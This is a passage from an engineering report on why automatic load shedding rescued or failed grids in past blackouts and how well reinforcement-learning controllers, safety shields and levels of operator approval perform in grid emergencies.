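| Texas, February 2021 | Frozen power stations | Relays played a minor part | 10,500 MW by operators, 276 MW by relays | 83% at 2 a.m. | Rescue by operators |
| Spain and Portugal, July 2021 | Two lines above a fire | Load shedding | 7,000 MW with pumps | 86% | Rescue |
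| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage control | Overvoltage relays | At least 3,400 MW | None | Load shedding made no difference |

### The five conditions

The Northeast had no automatic load shedding in 1965, and operators did nearly all the load shedding in Texas in 2021. Excluding these two cases leaves four rescues by relays and seven collapses. The Mumbai case covers only Tata Power's network. The scores below involve some judgement.

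| Condition | Four rescues | Seven collapses | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured the failing quantity | Met in 4 | Met in 5, not in 2 | Italy, 2003 |
| Within the design range | Met in 4 | Met in 2, not in 4, unclear in 1 | Northern India, 2012 |
| Generator settings coordinated | Met in none | Not met in 5, unclear in 2 | Western Europe, 2006 |
| Planned load was there to shed | Met in 2, not in 2 | Met in 1, not in 3, unclear in 3 | Spain and Portugal, July 2021 |
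| Faster than the decline | Met in 4 | Met in 1, not in 4, unclear in 2 | Texas, February 2021 |

In Ohio in 2003 and in Iberia in April 2025, relays measured frequency while something else was failing. The Iberian case is clearer. Digital Substation (2026) reports a total loss of load of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. But measuring the right quantity is not enough to save a grid, since Italy's relays did so in 2003 and the grid still collapsed.

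Whether a disturbance fell within the design range separates the rescues from the failures better. Northern India is the main exception, because it failed even though its relays should have been able to cut far more load than the 15% shortage. A design range applies only if the relays are in service and connected to the expected load. It also covers more than the size of a shortage. In Texas in 2021, for example, nobody had planned for the frequency to stay between the generators' limit and the first load-shedding step.

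Poor generator settings appear in every rescue, so they don't explain why some grids survived. In western Europe in 2006, they made the rescue much more disruptive for customers, but relays still stopped the fall in frequency.

The amount of load shed did not by itself determine whether a grid survived. Iberia's grid survived in July 2021 although some of the expected load shedding did not happen, while San Diego blacked out in 2011 even though its relays disconnected more load than the original shortage.

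Speed separates the groups best, but it is also the easiest condition to score with hindsight, because any scheme that fails can look too slow. A fairer test sets a limit in advance. If steps are 0.2 Hz apart and a relay and its breaker need 0.15 seconds, each step can take effect before the frequency reaches the next only if

rate of fall < 0.2 / 0.15 ≈ 1.3 Hz per second

Iberia in July 2021 passes this test, at about 0.6 Hz per second. A region that loses imports worth half its load fails it badly, at around 6 Hz per second. Texas in February 2021 passes by a factor of more than a thousand, but its relays might not have saved the grid, because the frequency fell slowly enough to settle between the two settings.

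### Türkiye, 31 March 2015

These conditions come from the disturbances they are meant to explain, so they need to be tested on other events. The most detailed test comes from Türkiye.

On the morning of the blackout, about 4,700 MW was flowing from eastern Türkiye, where hydro plants were running at full output, to the western cities. Four long lines on the route were out of service, as were all the series capacitors, which make a long line behave electrically like a shorter one. ENTSO-E's *Report on Blackout in Turkey on 31st March 2015* (2015), issued jointly with the Turkish grid operator, traces the first trip to a distance relay on the most heavily loaded line. The relay's limit was 125 ohms, and 1,816 A of ordinary load was enough to reach it. Operating staff did not know about this setting, just as Ontario's staff had not known about theirs in 1965.

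The other lines tripped within two seconds. About a second later the west also fell out of step with the rest of Europe and lost those imports. ENTSO-E gives these figures for the western island:

| Western Türkiye | |
|---|---|
| Load before the split | 21,870 MW |
| Supply lost from the east | about 4,700 MW |
| Imports lost from Europe | about 500 MW |
| Planned load shedding | 7,720 MW |
| Actual load shedding | 4,817 MW |
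| Load cut by a remedial action scheme | 377 MW |

The shortage was about 24% of load, and the plan provided for cutting 35%. The relays measured the right quantity, frequency, which was falling at about 0.5 Hz per second, well below the limit of 1.3 Hz per second. The three strongest conditions therefore all predict a rescue.

The prediction looked correct for a few seconds. Relays and the remedial action scheme had cut 5,194 MW of load to offset a loss of about 5,200 MW, and the frequency steadied. Then several large power plants disconnected at frequencies above 47.5 Hz, although Turkish rules required them to stay connected for at least ten minutes at those frequencies. The west blacked out about ten seconds after the split. According to the plants' owners, one gas plant producing 620 MW tripped on low frequency at about the moment of the split, and three more producing a total of 3,610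 MW tripped eight to ten seconds later.

The relays had no load left to cut. If they had shed the full 7,720 MW, the west would have had a surplus of about 2,900 MW, more than four times what was needed to cover the first gas plant. A higher frequency might have kept the other three connected. Shedding that much load could also have caused overvoltage, a risk ENTSO-E wants planners to consider before they add more load to the scheme. ENTSO-E also doubts that existing schemes can handle imbalances this large.

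Differences between individual feeders, or relays that did not operate, are more likely explanations for the missing load than a change in total demand. ENTSO-E attributes it to a difference between that day's demand and the reference day's, but the actual load was about 32,950 MW and the percentages in the same document imply a reference load of about 32,850 MW. The shortfall also varied by region, with relays cutting 96% of the planned amount in Thrace but only 41% in the western part of Middle Anatolia.

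The eastern island had the opposite problem, a surplus equal to 42% of its load. The frequency rose to 52.3 Hz, and about 14,000 MW of generation disconnected, roughly three times the surplus. The frequency then collapsed below 47 Hz. Similar disconnections had helped north-eastern Europe in 2006 because they removed less than the surplus. Türkiye's generators had no settings that would limit the disconnections to the size of the surplus.

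In western Türkiye, as in Iberia in July 2021, generators tripped because of their settings and relays shed less load than planned. But Iberia, like every other grid in the table that relays rescued, still had several load-shedding steps unused when its frequency stopped falling. This comparison is partly circular, because a fall that stops early always leaves later steps unused. Planners can avoid the circularity by designing the scheme beforehand to cover the largest likely loss of imports plus the generators likely to trip, even if relays shed only about 60% of the planned load, as they did in Türkiye.

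### Brazil in 2023 and Chile in 2025

Brazil's blackout of 15 August 2023 affected 25 states and the Federal District. In *O apagão e o lema do Chacrinha*, Santana (2023) gives an early figure of 19,000 MW of lost load and reports that protection wrongly disconnected a line between Quixadá and Fortaleza. According to Mercado&Consumo, the national grid operator (ONS) named poor voltage control at wind and solar plants as the root cause in its draft inquiry report.

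ONS could not reproduce the event in simulation with the data that plant owners had submitted when their plants entered service. Only data supplied after the blackout produced the right result, according to an ONS finding quoted by Brasil de Fato. This shows a weakness in the design-range condition, because engineers can test a scheme against a severe disturbance and still get the wrong answer if the generators in their model control voltage better than the real ones do.

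FGV Energia reports ONS's assessment that automatic load shedding worked satisfactorily in four of Brazil's five regions. In the North, it could not balance load and generation quickly enough, which fits the condition about speed. The results elsewhere qualify the condition about measuring the failing quantity, because voltage failed first but relays that respond to frequency still helped. A scheme has to measure whatever is failing when it acts, even if something else started the disturbance.

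In Brazil, too, ONS (2023) found that part of the load assigned to the distribution company Equatorial Alagoas did not disconnect at four of the load-shedding steps. ONS asked the company to explain, and the company disputed the finding. Alagoas is in the Northeast, one of the regions where ONS judged the overall result satisfactory, so the regional scheme could apparently tolerate some load failing to disconnect.

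At 15:16 on 25 February 2025, both circuits of a 500 kV line in Chile disconnected, and the national grid lost all 11,066 MW of its load, according to the official failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025). Academics commissioned by the grid coordinator to study how the failure spread concluded that Chile could have avoided the total collapse under several conditions. One was that automatic load shedding had disconnected only demand, which implies that it also disconnected generation. The blackout happened on a summer afternoon, when many feeders with solar panels would have been supplying part of their own load or exporting power.

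The collapse in Chile therefore supports the condition about available load, provided planners count the net relief from each feeder and not just its customers. Its size doesn't show whether the scheme was also too slow or whether more generators tripped than planners had assumed.

### How often relays and remedial action schemes go wrong

North American utilities report a misoperation if a relay fails to trip when it should or trips when it shouldn't. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of all relay operations. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers western North America, gives 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations, or 4.3%. The previous quarter's rate was 3.4%, the region's lowest on record, partly because there were unusually many operations (WECC, *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025*). In the central region that MRO oversees,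 the rate was nearly 6% in 2024 and on course for a similar level in 2025, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. The grid tolerates errors at this rate, and NERC concluded that the North American system continued to perform reliably in 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2026).

Most misoperations are needless trips. In the first quarter of 2025, all but one in the West were needless trips, and WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q1 2025* describes such trips as generally less influential than failures to trip. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, when parallel lines can take over the power, but in 1965 and 2003 those lines were already too heavily loaded to do so.

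Incorrect settings caused 40% of the West's misoperations in 2024 and 51% in early 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also found that they were the leading cause of unnecessary line trips. *System Disturbance and Blackout Analysis* (2023) reports that equipment failures have become rarer with modern digital relays, and that a supposed relay failure is often a wrong setting or an unsuitable use of the relay. So these everyday errors resemble the ones that spread the large blackouts.

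Misoperations appear far more often in large events. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* cites NERC figures that put them in 34 of 60 transmission-related events in 2024 and 46 of 70 in 2023. This doesn't show that they caused more than half of those events. If each relay operation has a 4.3% chance of being wrong, an event with 20 operations has a 58% chance of including at least one error:

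1 − 0.957²⁰ ≈ 0.58

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they are not under stress, but it shows how most large events can involve errors even when the error rate is low.

*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* found that protective relays were "involved in one way or another" in 75% of major disturbances from 1984 through 1988. This widely repeated figure does not show how often relays failed, because they operate in almost every disturbance, often correctly. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) makes the much stronger claim that more than 70% of major disturbances were partly due to relay failures.

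A current failure rate is harder to find for remedial action schemes. In *Industry experience with special protection schemes*, Anderson and LeReverend (1996) warned that failing to detect the right conditions or act on them could be very costly, but industry experience from the 1990s is weak evidence about today's schemes. The western North American grid had more than 190 schemes when Vaiman, Hines and colleagues (2013) reviewed them. About 7% were safety nets for extreme events, the class that included the San Onofre scheme.

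For *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (2025), Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues surveyed and interviewed grid companies and found that few had assessed the risk probabilistically before installing a protection scheme. The Norwegian operator has hundreds of schemes and changes their settings about 2,000 times a year, often by hand. An error rate of one in 1,000 would leave two wrong settings a year. The Swedish and Finnish operators worry that old schemes will fail or act needlessly as the grid around them changes.

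One consultancy in that survey considered failing to act generally worse than acting needlessly, which favours schemes with several independent triggers. San Diego is a strong counterexample, because the most harmful action there was unnecessary.

### Why hidden failures appear at the worst time

A hidden failure is a defect that has no effect until another event exposes it. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (Elizondo de la Garza, 2000) counts broken parts, outdated settings and human errors as hidden failures, and identifies 33 ways they can affect protection systems.

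A distance relay shows why some defects stay hidden. Its zone 3 sends a trip signal only when two contacts are closed. One closes when the relay detects a distant fault, and the other closes when a timer runs out. If the timer contact sticks closed, nothing happens until there is a distant fault, because the detector contact is still open. When a distant fault occurs, the relay disconnects a healthy line at once, without giving a relay closer to the fault time to clear it. A stuck zone 1 contact, by contrast, trips the line immediately, so staff discover it.

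These defects are more likely to show up when the grid is under stress, because a fault or an overload makes many detectors operate at the same time and in the same area. A second line may then trip close to the first, where the grid is already weak. An error rate from ordinary days therefore probably understates the risk in an emergency. Routine tests can find a stuck contact, but they will miss an outdated setting if they use the same outdated assumptions. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) proposes finding the places where such a failure could start a cascade, so that utilities can fix the most dangerous ones first.

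### Successful schemes leave few records

Collapses lead to inquiries, but a scheme that works may leave only a log entry. Suppose that load-shedding schemes act in 100 emergencies and stop the decline in 90. If investigators study all ten collapses but only ten of the successes, schemes that work 90% of the time will appear to work only half the time in the published record.

The actual imbalance may be large. Relays in western North America operate well over 1,000 times a quarter, while WECC says the region typically has fewer than one event a year in the more serious categories. Most of those operations clear ordinary faults and are not rescues, but the inquiries don't show how many prevented something worse. *SIPS the unknown superheroes of the power system* (2026), a paper for the international grid engineers' association CIGRE, describes the story of these schemes as "not often told".

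In a less familiar success, Great Britain's load shedding stopped a fall in frequency in 2008. Vaiman and colleagues report that four generating units and some embedded generation tripped, and the frequency fell to 48.795 Hz. The scheme cut 1.5% of demand instead of the expected 6.5%, because the frequency had barely passed the 48.8 Hz threshold and the relays were not perfectly accurate. Local companies had instructions to reconnect customers within 20 to 40 minutes. The scheme worked after disconnecting less than a quarter of the planned load, which is more evidence that a grid can recover from a mild disturbance even if some of that load stays connected.

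Even well-known rescues can be credited to the wrong cause. Vaiman and colleagues credit grid operators with preventing a blackout in Europe in 2006, but UCTE's figures show that relays made nearly all the load cuts. For Texas in 2021, the usual error is to credit relays with load cuts that operators ordered.

Some of the missing records would count against automatic schemes. A needless action on a quiet day also leaves only a log entry, and a scheme that has never acted has no record of success or failure. The San Onofre scheme, for example, had never operated before it blacked out San Diego.

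Selection also distorts the comparison between rescues and collapses. When generators stay connected, relays cut less load or none, and the event may be too small to attract an inquiry. Good generator settings could therefore be preventing many emergencies that don't appear in the table. The failure of these settings in all four rescues by relays doesn't show that they are irrelevant to the outcome.

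### What a dozen events can support

There are too few events to establish a rule by counting. Nine of the eleven events in the count have a clear score for speed, and five of those met the condition, including all four rescues. If speed had no bearing on the outcome, all four rescues would fall among those five in 5 of 126 possible arrangements, or about one in 25. With five conditions to choose from, the chance that at least one would show a pattern this strong is nearly one in five, if the conditions are independent. Adding Türkiye weakens the pattern for speed, raising the probability that it arose by chance to one in 14. All these odds overstate the evidence, because the conditions were drawn from the same events used to test them.

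The events are not independent either, because several involved the same kinds of generator settings and utilities changed their schemes after earlier blackouts. The table also spans sixty years and includes grids of very different sizes with different equipment.

For some of these conditions, physics is stronger evidence than the number of cases. Cutting load cannot absorb excess reactive power, and a relay that needs 0.15 seconds to complete its step cannot finish before the frequency passes the next step 0.03 seconds later. One well-recorded event is enough to show that such a failure can happen, but estimating how often it will happen takes many more. A learned controller trained only on inquiries would likewise have too few ordinary successes in its data.

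Grid companies may already have better data. Vaiman and colleagues describe a western North American standard that requires analysis of remedial action schemes across the region. If utilities published each operation with its trigger, the load or generation it cut and the recorded frequency and voltage, researchers could calculate how often these schemes succeed, fail and act needlessly.

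## What can learned controllers do in a grid emergency today?

In simulation, learned controllers can decide within seconds how much load to cut or how to steady generators after a fault, and some have outperformed the fixed rules that researchers compared them with. The evidence is still limited because the simulated grids are small, some of the comparison rules are weak, and much of the work models overloaded lines instead of collapsing frequency or voltage.

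### How a controller learns to cut load

Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that score well. Trial and error on a live grid could cause blackouts, so the controllers train in a simulator.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to restore voltage after a short circuit. They used a standard test grid with ten generators and 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The controller receives the voltage at four buses and the share of load still connected at three of them. At each step it can cut up to 20% of the original load at each of those three buses.

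The score, called the reward, falls when voltage is too low and when the controller cuts load. Voltage must return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds after the fault ends, to 90% within 0.5 seconds and to 95% within 1.5 seconds. If any voltage is still below 95% after four seconds, the controller loses 1,000 points at every step.

The controller is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The training program makes small random changes to the weights, simulates several faults with each version and moves the weights toward the versions that scored best. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the controller runs only one quick calculation on each new set of measurements.

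The first version broke the limits. After a fault at one bus, the voltage at three of the four buses did not reach 90% in time. A second version added a separate safety term to the reward. The training program doubled the term's weight whenever a simulated run was unsafe and halved it otherwise. This version met all the limits and did better than the first on a fault at a bus where no training fault had occurred. Vu and colleagues showed results for only these two faults, so the result is promising but provides little evidence of reliability.

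### A fixed table and a learned rule

Load shedding by frequency makes a simpler example. Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 10,000 MW of generators running, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a shortage of 1,000 MW. Fixed relays cut 500 MW at each of 49.0, 48.8 and 48.6 Hz. A learned rule has picked up from simulations that a faster fall means a larger shortage. In effect, it reverses the formula for the rate of change of frequency:

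shortage = 2H × rate / f₀

The frequency falls at 0.625 Hz per second, which under the rule gives an estimated shortage of 10%. The rule can cut 1,000 MW after about 0.3 seconds, when the frequency is still 49.8 Hz. The relays don't restore the balance until the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz. The early cut could therefore keep small generators from tripping at 49.5 Hz, like those that made the European rescue of 2006 so disruptive.

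However, the rule depends on an accurate estimate of inertia. The table shows what happens if the rule was trained only on simulations with an inertia constant of 4 seconds and the real grid has a different one. The table's figures don't account for governors, relay delays or the response of load to frequency.

| Real inertia constant | Fall in frequency | Fixed relays cut | Learned rule cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
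| 3 s | 0.83 Hz per second | 1,000 MW | 1,330 MW |
| 4 s | 0.63 Hz per second | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 6 s | 0.42 Hz per second | 1,000 MW | 670 MW |

The fixed relays cut the right amount each time because they cut more only if the frequency keeps falling. A learned rule can also measure again and cut more, but it can't quickly undo an excessive cut. Local measurements can also mislead it. In Iberia in July 2021, an estimate based on the rate at which frequency fell at one location would have overstated the shortage by about 70%.

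Varying the inertia during training and giving the controller data on which generators are running would reduce these errors. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) describes adaptive schemes that estimate the shortage from measured frequency with ordinary equations, so machine learning isn't essential.

### How the reward changes the amount cut

More generators may disconnect after the first loss. In the same example, suppose there is a 19% chance that another 500 MW will trip and a 1% chance that another 1,500 MW will. The controller can act only once, and the grid blacks out if the cut is smaller than the total shortage. The reward takes off one point for every 100 MW cut and a fixed penalty for a blackout. The average scores are:

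| Blackout penalty | Cut nothing | Cut 1,000 MW | Cut 1,500 MW | Cut 2,500 MW | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −12 | −15.1 | −25 | Nothing |
| 20 | −20 | −14 | −15.2 | −25 | 1,000 MW |
| 110 | −110 | −32 | −16.1 | −25 | 1,500 MW |
| 2,000 | −2,000 | −410 | −35 | −25 | 2,500 MW |

With a blackout penalty of 10, the controller learns to let the grid collapse. With a penalty of 20, it disconnects exactly enough load to cover the initial shortage, and the grid blacks out one time in five. With a penalty of 110, each megawatt of the grid's 11,000 MW load counts the same whether a blackout or the controller disconnects it.

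Blackouts last longer than load shedding, which is a good reason to raise the blackout penalty, but at a penalty of 2,000 the controller sheds load equal to two and a half times the initial shortage. In four out of five cases, this leaves a surplus of 1,500 MW, which could raise the frequency or voltage enough to trip generators. Training would never correct the excess shedding because the reward has no term for a surplus.

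Justin and Paternain (2024), in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same trade-off on a simulated 68-bus grid. Their controller cuts load in advance when a model predicts that one of a set of line faults would push the frequency outside 59.5 to 60.5 Hz. With no reward for safety, it made 56% of the unsafe cases safe. This rose to 77% with a safety weight of 1 and 92% with a weight of 20, but at 20 the controller cut about twice as much load as with no safety reward. They say their controller outperforms conventional load shedding, but in their results they compare only learned versions.

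### From Grid Mind to the competitions

Research on these controllers grew quickly from about 2019. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented Grid Mind, which adjusted generator voltages on a 14-bus grid and did well in tens of thousands of simulated scenarios. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) found that this test had been easy. The controller had learned two sets of voltage settings, and one or the other worked in every scenario. Even the heaviest load never pulled the voltage too low.

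Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned load shedding for low voltage and dynamic braking, which slows accelerating generators by briefly connecting a large electrical load. Their laboratory, PNNL (2019), reported that the method cut the number of affected customers by 20% to 65% in a test environment and shortened recovery by 16% on average. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that learned load shedding acted sooner and more effectively than a conventional low-voltage relay.

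The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions set a slower task. Contestants' software had to keep a simulated grid running for long periods by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations and changing generator output. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) trained a controller for a similar task on a single scenario. The controller then kept a 14-bus grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 other scenarios.

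Larger grids proved much harder. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, built a benchmark with several European grid companies on the simulator that the competitions used. A controller scores 1 if the grid survives a simulated month. These are the results for PPO, a widely used learning method, when it could choose from a short list of switching actions:

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO with the better of two hand-written rules |
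|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 buses, with unexpected line outages | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, with unexpected line outages | 0.04 | 0.28 |

One of the hand-written rules leaves the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its limit. The other also returns substations to their original layout when the danger has passed. Much of the improvement therefore came from simple operators' rules. Learned controllers might improve on these low scores with other methods or more computing time, because Marchesini and colleagues tested standard methods and allowed each at most 48 hours. The simulator also works in five-minute steps. That is fast enough to relieve an overloaded line in many cases, but in April 2025 the Iberian grid went from its first large trip to collapse in under 30 seconds.

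### Results from 2026

Of the 2026 studies, *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues) comes closest to a real emergency. Its controllers damp the swings in generator speed and angle that follow a short circuit. Training started from a conventional controller and improved on it, which is safer than starting from random actions. On the 39-bus test grid, the controllers steadied the generators in all 24 trials, which covered five faults from training and three new ones. They cut the average time to stability by 72.4% and used 7 to 14 times less control power than a centralized baseline.

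The result is strong, but the test was small. Even if the trials were independent, 24 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The uncertainty is larger because the trials covered only eight different faults.

A well-designed fixed rule can still match a learned controller on slower tasks. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid with 36 substations, 59 lines and one large storage plant. Their controller received 187 numbers, including load, line flows and stored energy. At each step it set ten generators to one of five output levels and could reconnect one line. It earned a point for each step, lost points for overloads, line trips, power imbalances and letting the storage get too full or too empty, and lost 50 points if the grid collapsed.

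With accurate load data, the learned controller scored 2,913 on average over about ten simulated days. A hand-written rule that kept the storage about half full scored 2,952, and both kept the grid running to the end every time. A simpler rule that ignored the storage level lasted only 70% of that time on average. If Hu and colleagues had compared the learned controller only with the simpler rule, machine learning would have looked essential. The learned controller did keep line loading lower than the better rule did, with a line above 80% of its limit about 1.1% of the time, compared with 2.5%.

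*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) compares its learned controllers with a weak baseline. They easily beat a "business as usual" policy on 500 unseen load patterns, but that policy, unlike real operators, leaves nearly all generators at their old output when load changes.

*PowerZooJax* (2026) used a fairer comparison on a local distribution grid. Under heavy load, the best learned controllers let voltage leave its permitted range in 0.23 steps per run, compared with 0.33 for a fixed rule that adjusts reactive power according to voltage. A version trained with explicit safety constraints did much worse, at 0.83. A constrained controller in *RL2Grid* also performed poorly and still often broke its limits. Adding a safety term, which helped Vu and colleagues, therefore does not reliably improve a controller.

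### Unfamiliar layouts, bad data and attacks

Emergencies often change the layout of a grid, and learned controllers can handle this badly. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) found that controllers from the competitions struggled when lines disconnected and were vulnerable to disturbed measurements. It proposes training a second program to search for harmful disturbances, then training the controller against them. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (2022), Huang, Chen and colleagues instead trained controllers to adjust quickly to new conditions. These controllers outperformed other leading methods on a simulated 300-bus grid.

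Wrong load data did only moderate harm in simulations by Hu and colleagues. They made swings in load 40% larger than in training and did not retrain the controllers. With uncorrected load forecasts, 90% of runs lasted the full ten days, compared with 96% when a statistical filter corrected the forecasts using noisy measurements and 98% with perfect load data. Correcting the data is attractive because engineers can do it without changing the controller. But the model leaves out frequency and voltage, so we can't tell from these simulations how bad data would affect a controller during a frequency collapse.

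Missing data can also make a controller look safer than it is. Justin and Paternain used fast learned classifiers to judge whether each load cut had made the grid safe. When they removed the measurements from a quarter of the buses, one classifier labeled 99% of cases safe, but only 84% were safe in a full simulation of the same controller with complete data. With another classifier, the share labeled safe fell from 82% to 54%. In a real emergency, the first error could stop load shedding too early, and the second could cause needless cuts.

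Fixed load-shedding schemes can make some attacks worse. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) simulated two attacks meant to destabilize the same grid from the same starting conditions. Cutting the load at one particular bus stopped the first attack but made the second worse, so a scheme that always cut load there couldn't handle both. A learned controller might choose better if the attacker hasn't also falsified its measurements.

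Errors in the simulator are harder to find because they affect both training and testing. Justin and Paternain replaced most of their simulation with classifiers, which cut training from 125 hours to about an hour or less. The controller appeared to make 82% of cases safe according to one classifier, but only 76% in the full simulation. Errors in the full simulation itself can be found only by comparing it with real disturbances. The grid operators in South Australia in 2016 and Brazil in 2023 lacked accurate data on how some power plants would behave, and a controller trained on their models would have learned to rely on those plants.

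### What a safety shield can check

A safety shield is a fixed check between a learned controller and the grid. The controller proposes an action, and the shield predicts its effect and allows it only if the prediction stays within stated limits. The shield does not depend on what the controller learned, so it can block a bad action even in a situation that never occurred in training.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built a shield that simulates one step ahead. It permits an action only if

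predicted flow / line limit ≤ 0.98

for every line. Otherwise the shield replaces the action with no action at all. The hierarchical version splits the work between a learned upper level, which picks a general action, and a lower level that checks whether it is feasible. Malik disconnected a line on a 14-bus grid and ran each version for up to 200 steps:

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
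|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| With the shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with the shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped on this grid. On a larger grid that the controllers had not seen in training, the learned controller alone and the full system both survived all 200 steps, with peak loadings of 88% and 87%, so that test provides little evidence of whether the shield helps. According to Malik's appendix, the controllers could only do nothing or disconnect a line. Disconnecting lines usually weakens a grid, so a controller that always did nothing might have performed as well, but Malik did not test one.

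As the 114% in the table shows, a shield cannot always prevent overloads, because after a line trips, the remaining lines may be overloaded whatever the controller does next. Blocking an action does not help if doing nothing is also unsafe. In a frequency collapse, for example, cutting no load may be the most dangerous choice.

The shield's prediction can also be wrong. If real flows are 5% higher than the model predicts, an action that passes with a predicted line load of 98% will load the line to 103%. The 2% margin covers only errors of up to 2%. A larger margin allows for larger errors but blocks more actions, including some that might have saved the grid. If the shield uses the same load estimate as the controller, an error in that estimate can make both wrong.

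A shield also ignores any quantity it was not designed to check. Malik's shield checks line loading, so it would generally allow an action that reduced the flow on busy lines. In Spain in April 2025, lighter flows were part of the problem because they raised the voltage. Checking voltage and frequency too would help, but the shield would have to run a much more detailed model in a fraction of a second. Even then, it would allow actions that relied on South Australia's wind farms if its model lacked their limit on voltage dips.

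### What grid companies use

It is uncertain whether any learned controller was acting without operator approval on a live transmission grid by late 2026. The results above come from simulations, and several of the researchers intended their software to advise operators. PNNL described its emergency method as decision support. Subramanian and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Dutch grid operator TenneT, wrote of agents that suggest actions. This is weak evidence that no controller acts alone, because grid companies can run pilots without publishing them. A company trying one would have good reason to start with generator voltage settings, because changing them is easier to reverse than cutting off customers.

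Grid companies use machine learning for other work. Utility Dive (2026) lists forecasting load and weather, managing trees near power lines, and demand response, in which customers reduce their electricity use on request. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that could give operators information and recommendations in real time, but a person would still make the decision.

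Some newer control-room tools use language models, which produce text for a person to read, whereas the numerical controllers in these tests turn measurements into commands, such as opening a particular breaker. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, offers a test version of an assistant that answers questions in plain English about alarms and network data. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar alarm tool from a US national laboratory. Such an assistant might have helped the operators in Ohio in 2003 if it was still receiving alarm data. It would have been no use in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, because nobody had time to read its advice.

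OATI, which sells software to the power industry, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that staff from the California grid operator and other organizations discussed real deployments of such AI at an engineering conference in 2026. A control room can use a language model without giving it the ability to operate equipment.

Marchesini and colleagues consider more realistic simulators necessary for deploying learned controllers. Their benchmark uses synthetic data, and real transmission grids can have thousands of buses. They also want tests to cover the failure of each component, since random outages may miss the most dangerous one.

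### Learned settings for ordinary relays

A learned model can also help plan load shedding without operating any breakers itself. Ordinary relays then act in the emergency, and engineers can check the settings or the schedule beforehand. In *A Corrective Frequency-Constrained Unit Commitment with Data-driven Estimation of Optimal UFLS* (2025), Sarvarizadeh, Sigrist and colleagues fitted a model that estimates how much load shedding each possible generator failure would require. Planners can use the estimate when scheduling which power plants to run, weighing the cost of more reserves against the load they would have to cut. The researchers tested the method in simulations of a real Spanish island grid.

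*AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* calculates relay settings from a prediction of how frequency will behave. It uses optimization, not machine learning, and plans for a 25% shortage. A learned model could do part of this job, such as forecasting the power flow on each feeder. A utility could then take feeders off the load-shedding list while they are exporting solar power and put them back in the evening.

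This is probably a safer first use than direct control, because the relays still act only when the frequency falls, although a bad forecast changes which customers lose supply or how much load a step cuts. However, each update could introduce an error, and updating one scheme every hour would mean 8,760 changes a year, more than four times as many as Norway's grid operator makes across all its protection schemes. An automatic check could reject any update that left too little load on the relays, but it would need accurate measurements from the feeders.

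## Should a learned controller be allowed to act without approval in a grid emergency?

On the evidence available in late 2026, a learned controller should not yet cut off customers without approval. There is a good case for letting one choose settings for ordinary relays, and a reasonable case for letting one take small, reversible actions within fixed limits. Relays have acted without approval for decades, so the dispute is about machine learning, not automation in general.

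### Four levels of authority

A grid company could give a learned controller any of four levels of authority:

| Level | What the controller does | What operates the breakers | Main limit on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommends an action | An operator | The operator can refuse |
| Choosing settings | Sets relay thresholds or selects feeders in advance | Ordinary relays | Engineers or software can check the settings before an emergency |
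| Acting within a shield | Picks an action during the emergency | The controller, if a fixed check allows it | The shield blocks actions that it predicts will break a limit |
| Acting alone | Picks an action during the emergency | The controller | Only the ordinary protection of each line and generator |

A learned controller needs emergency authority whether it acts within a shield or alone. Emergency authority is permission to disconnect load, generators or lines in a disturbance without a person's approval.

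The risk also depends on the action. If a controller connects a shunt reactor needlessly, the voltage drops a little and an operator can switch the reactor off again, but needlessly disconnecting a tenth of a country cuts off people's power at once.

### The argument for emergency authority

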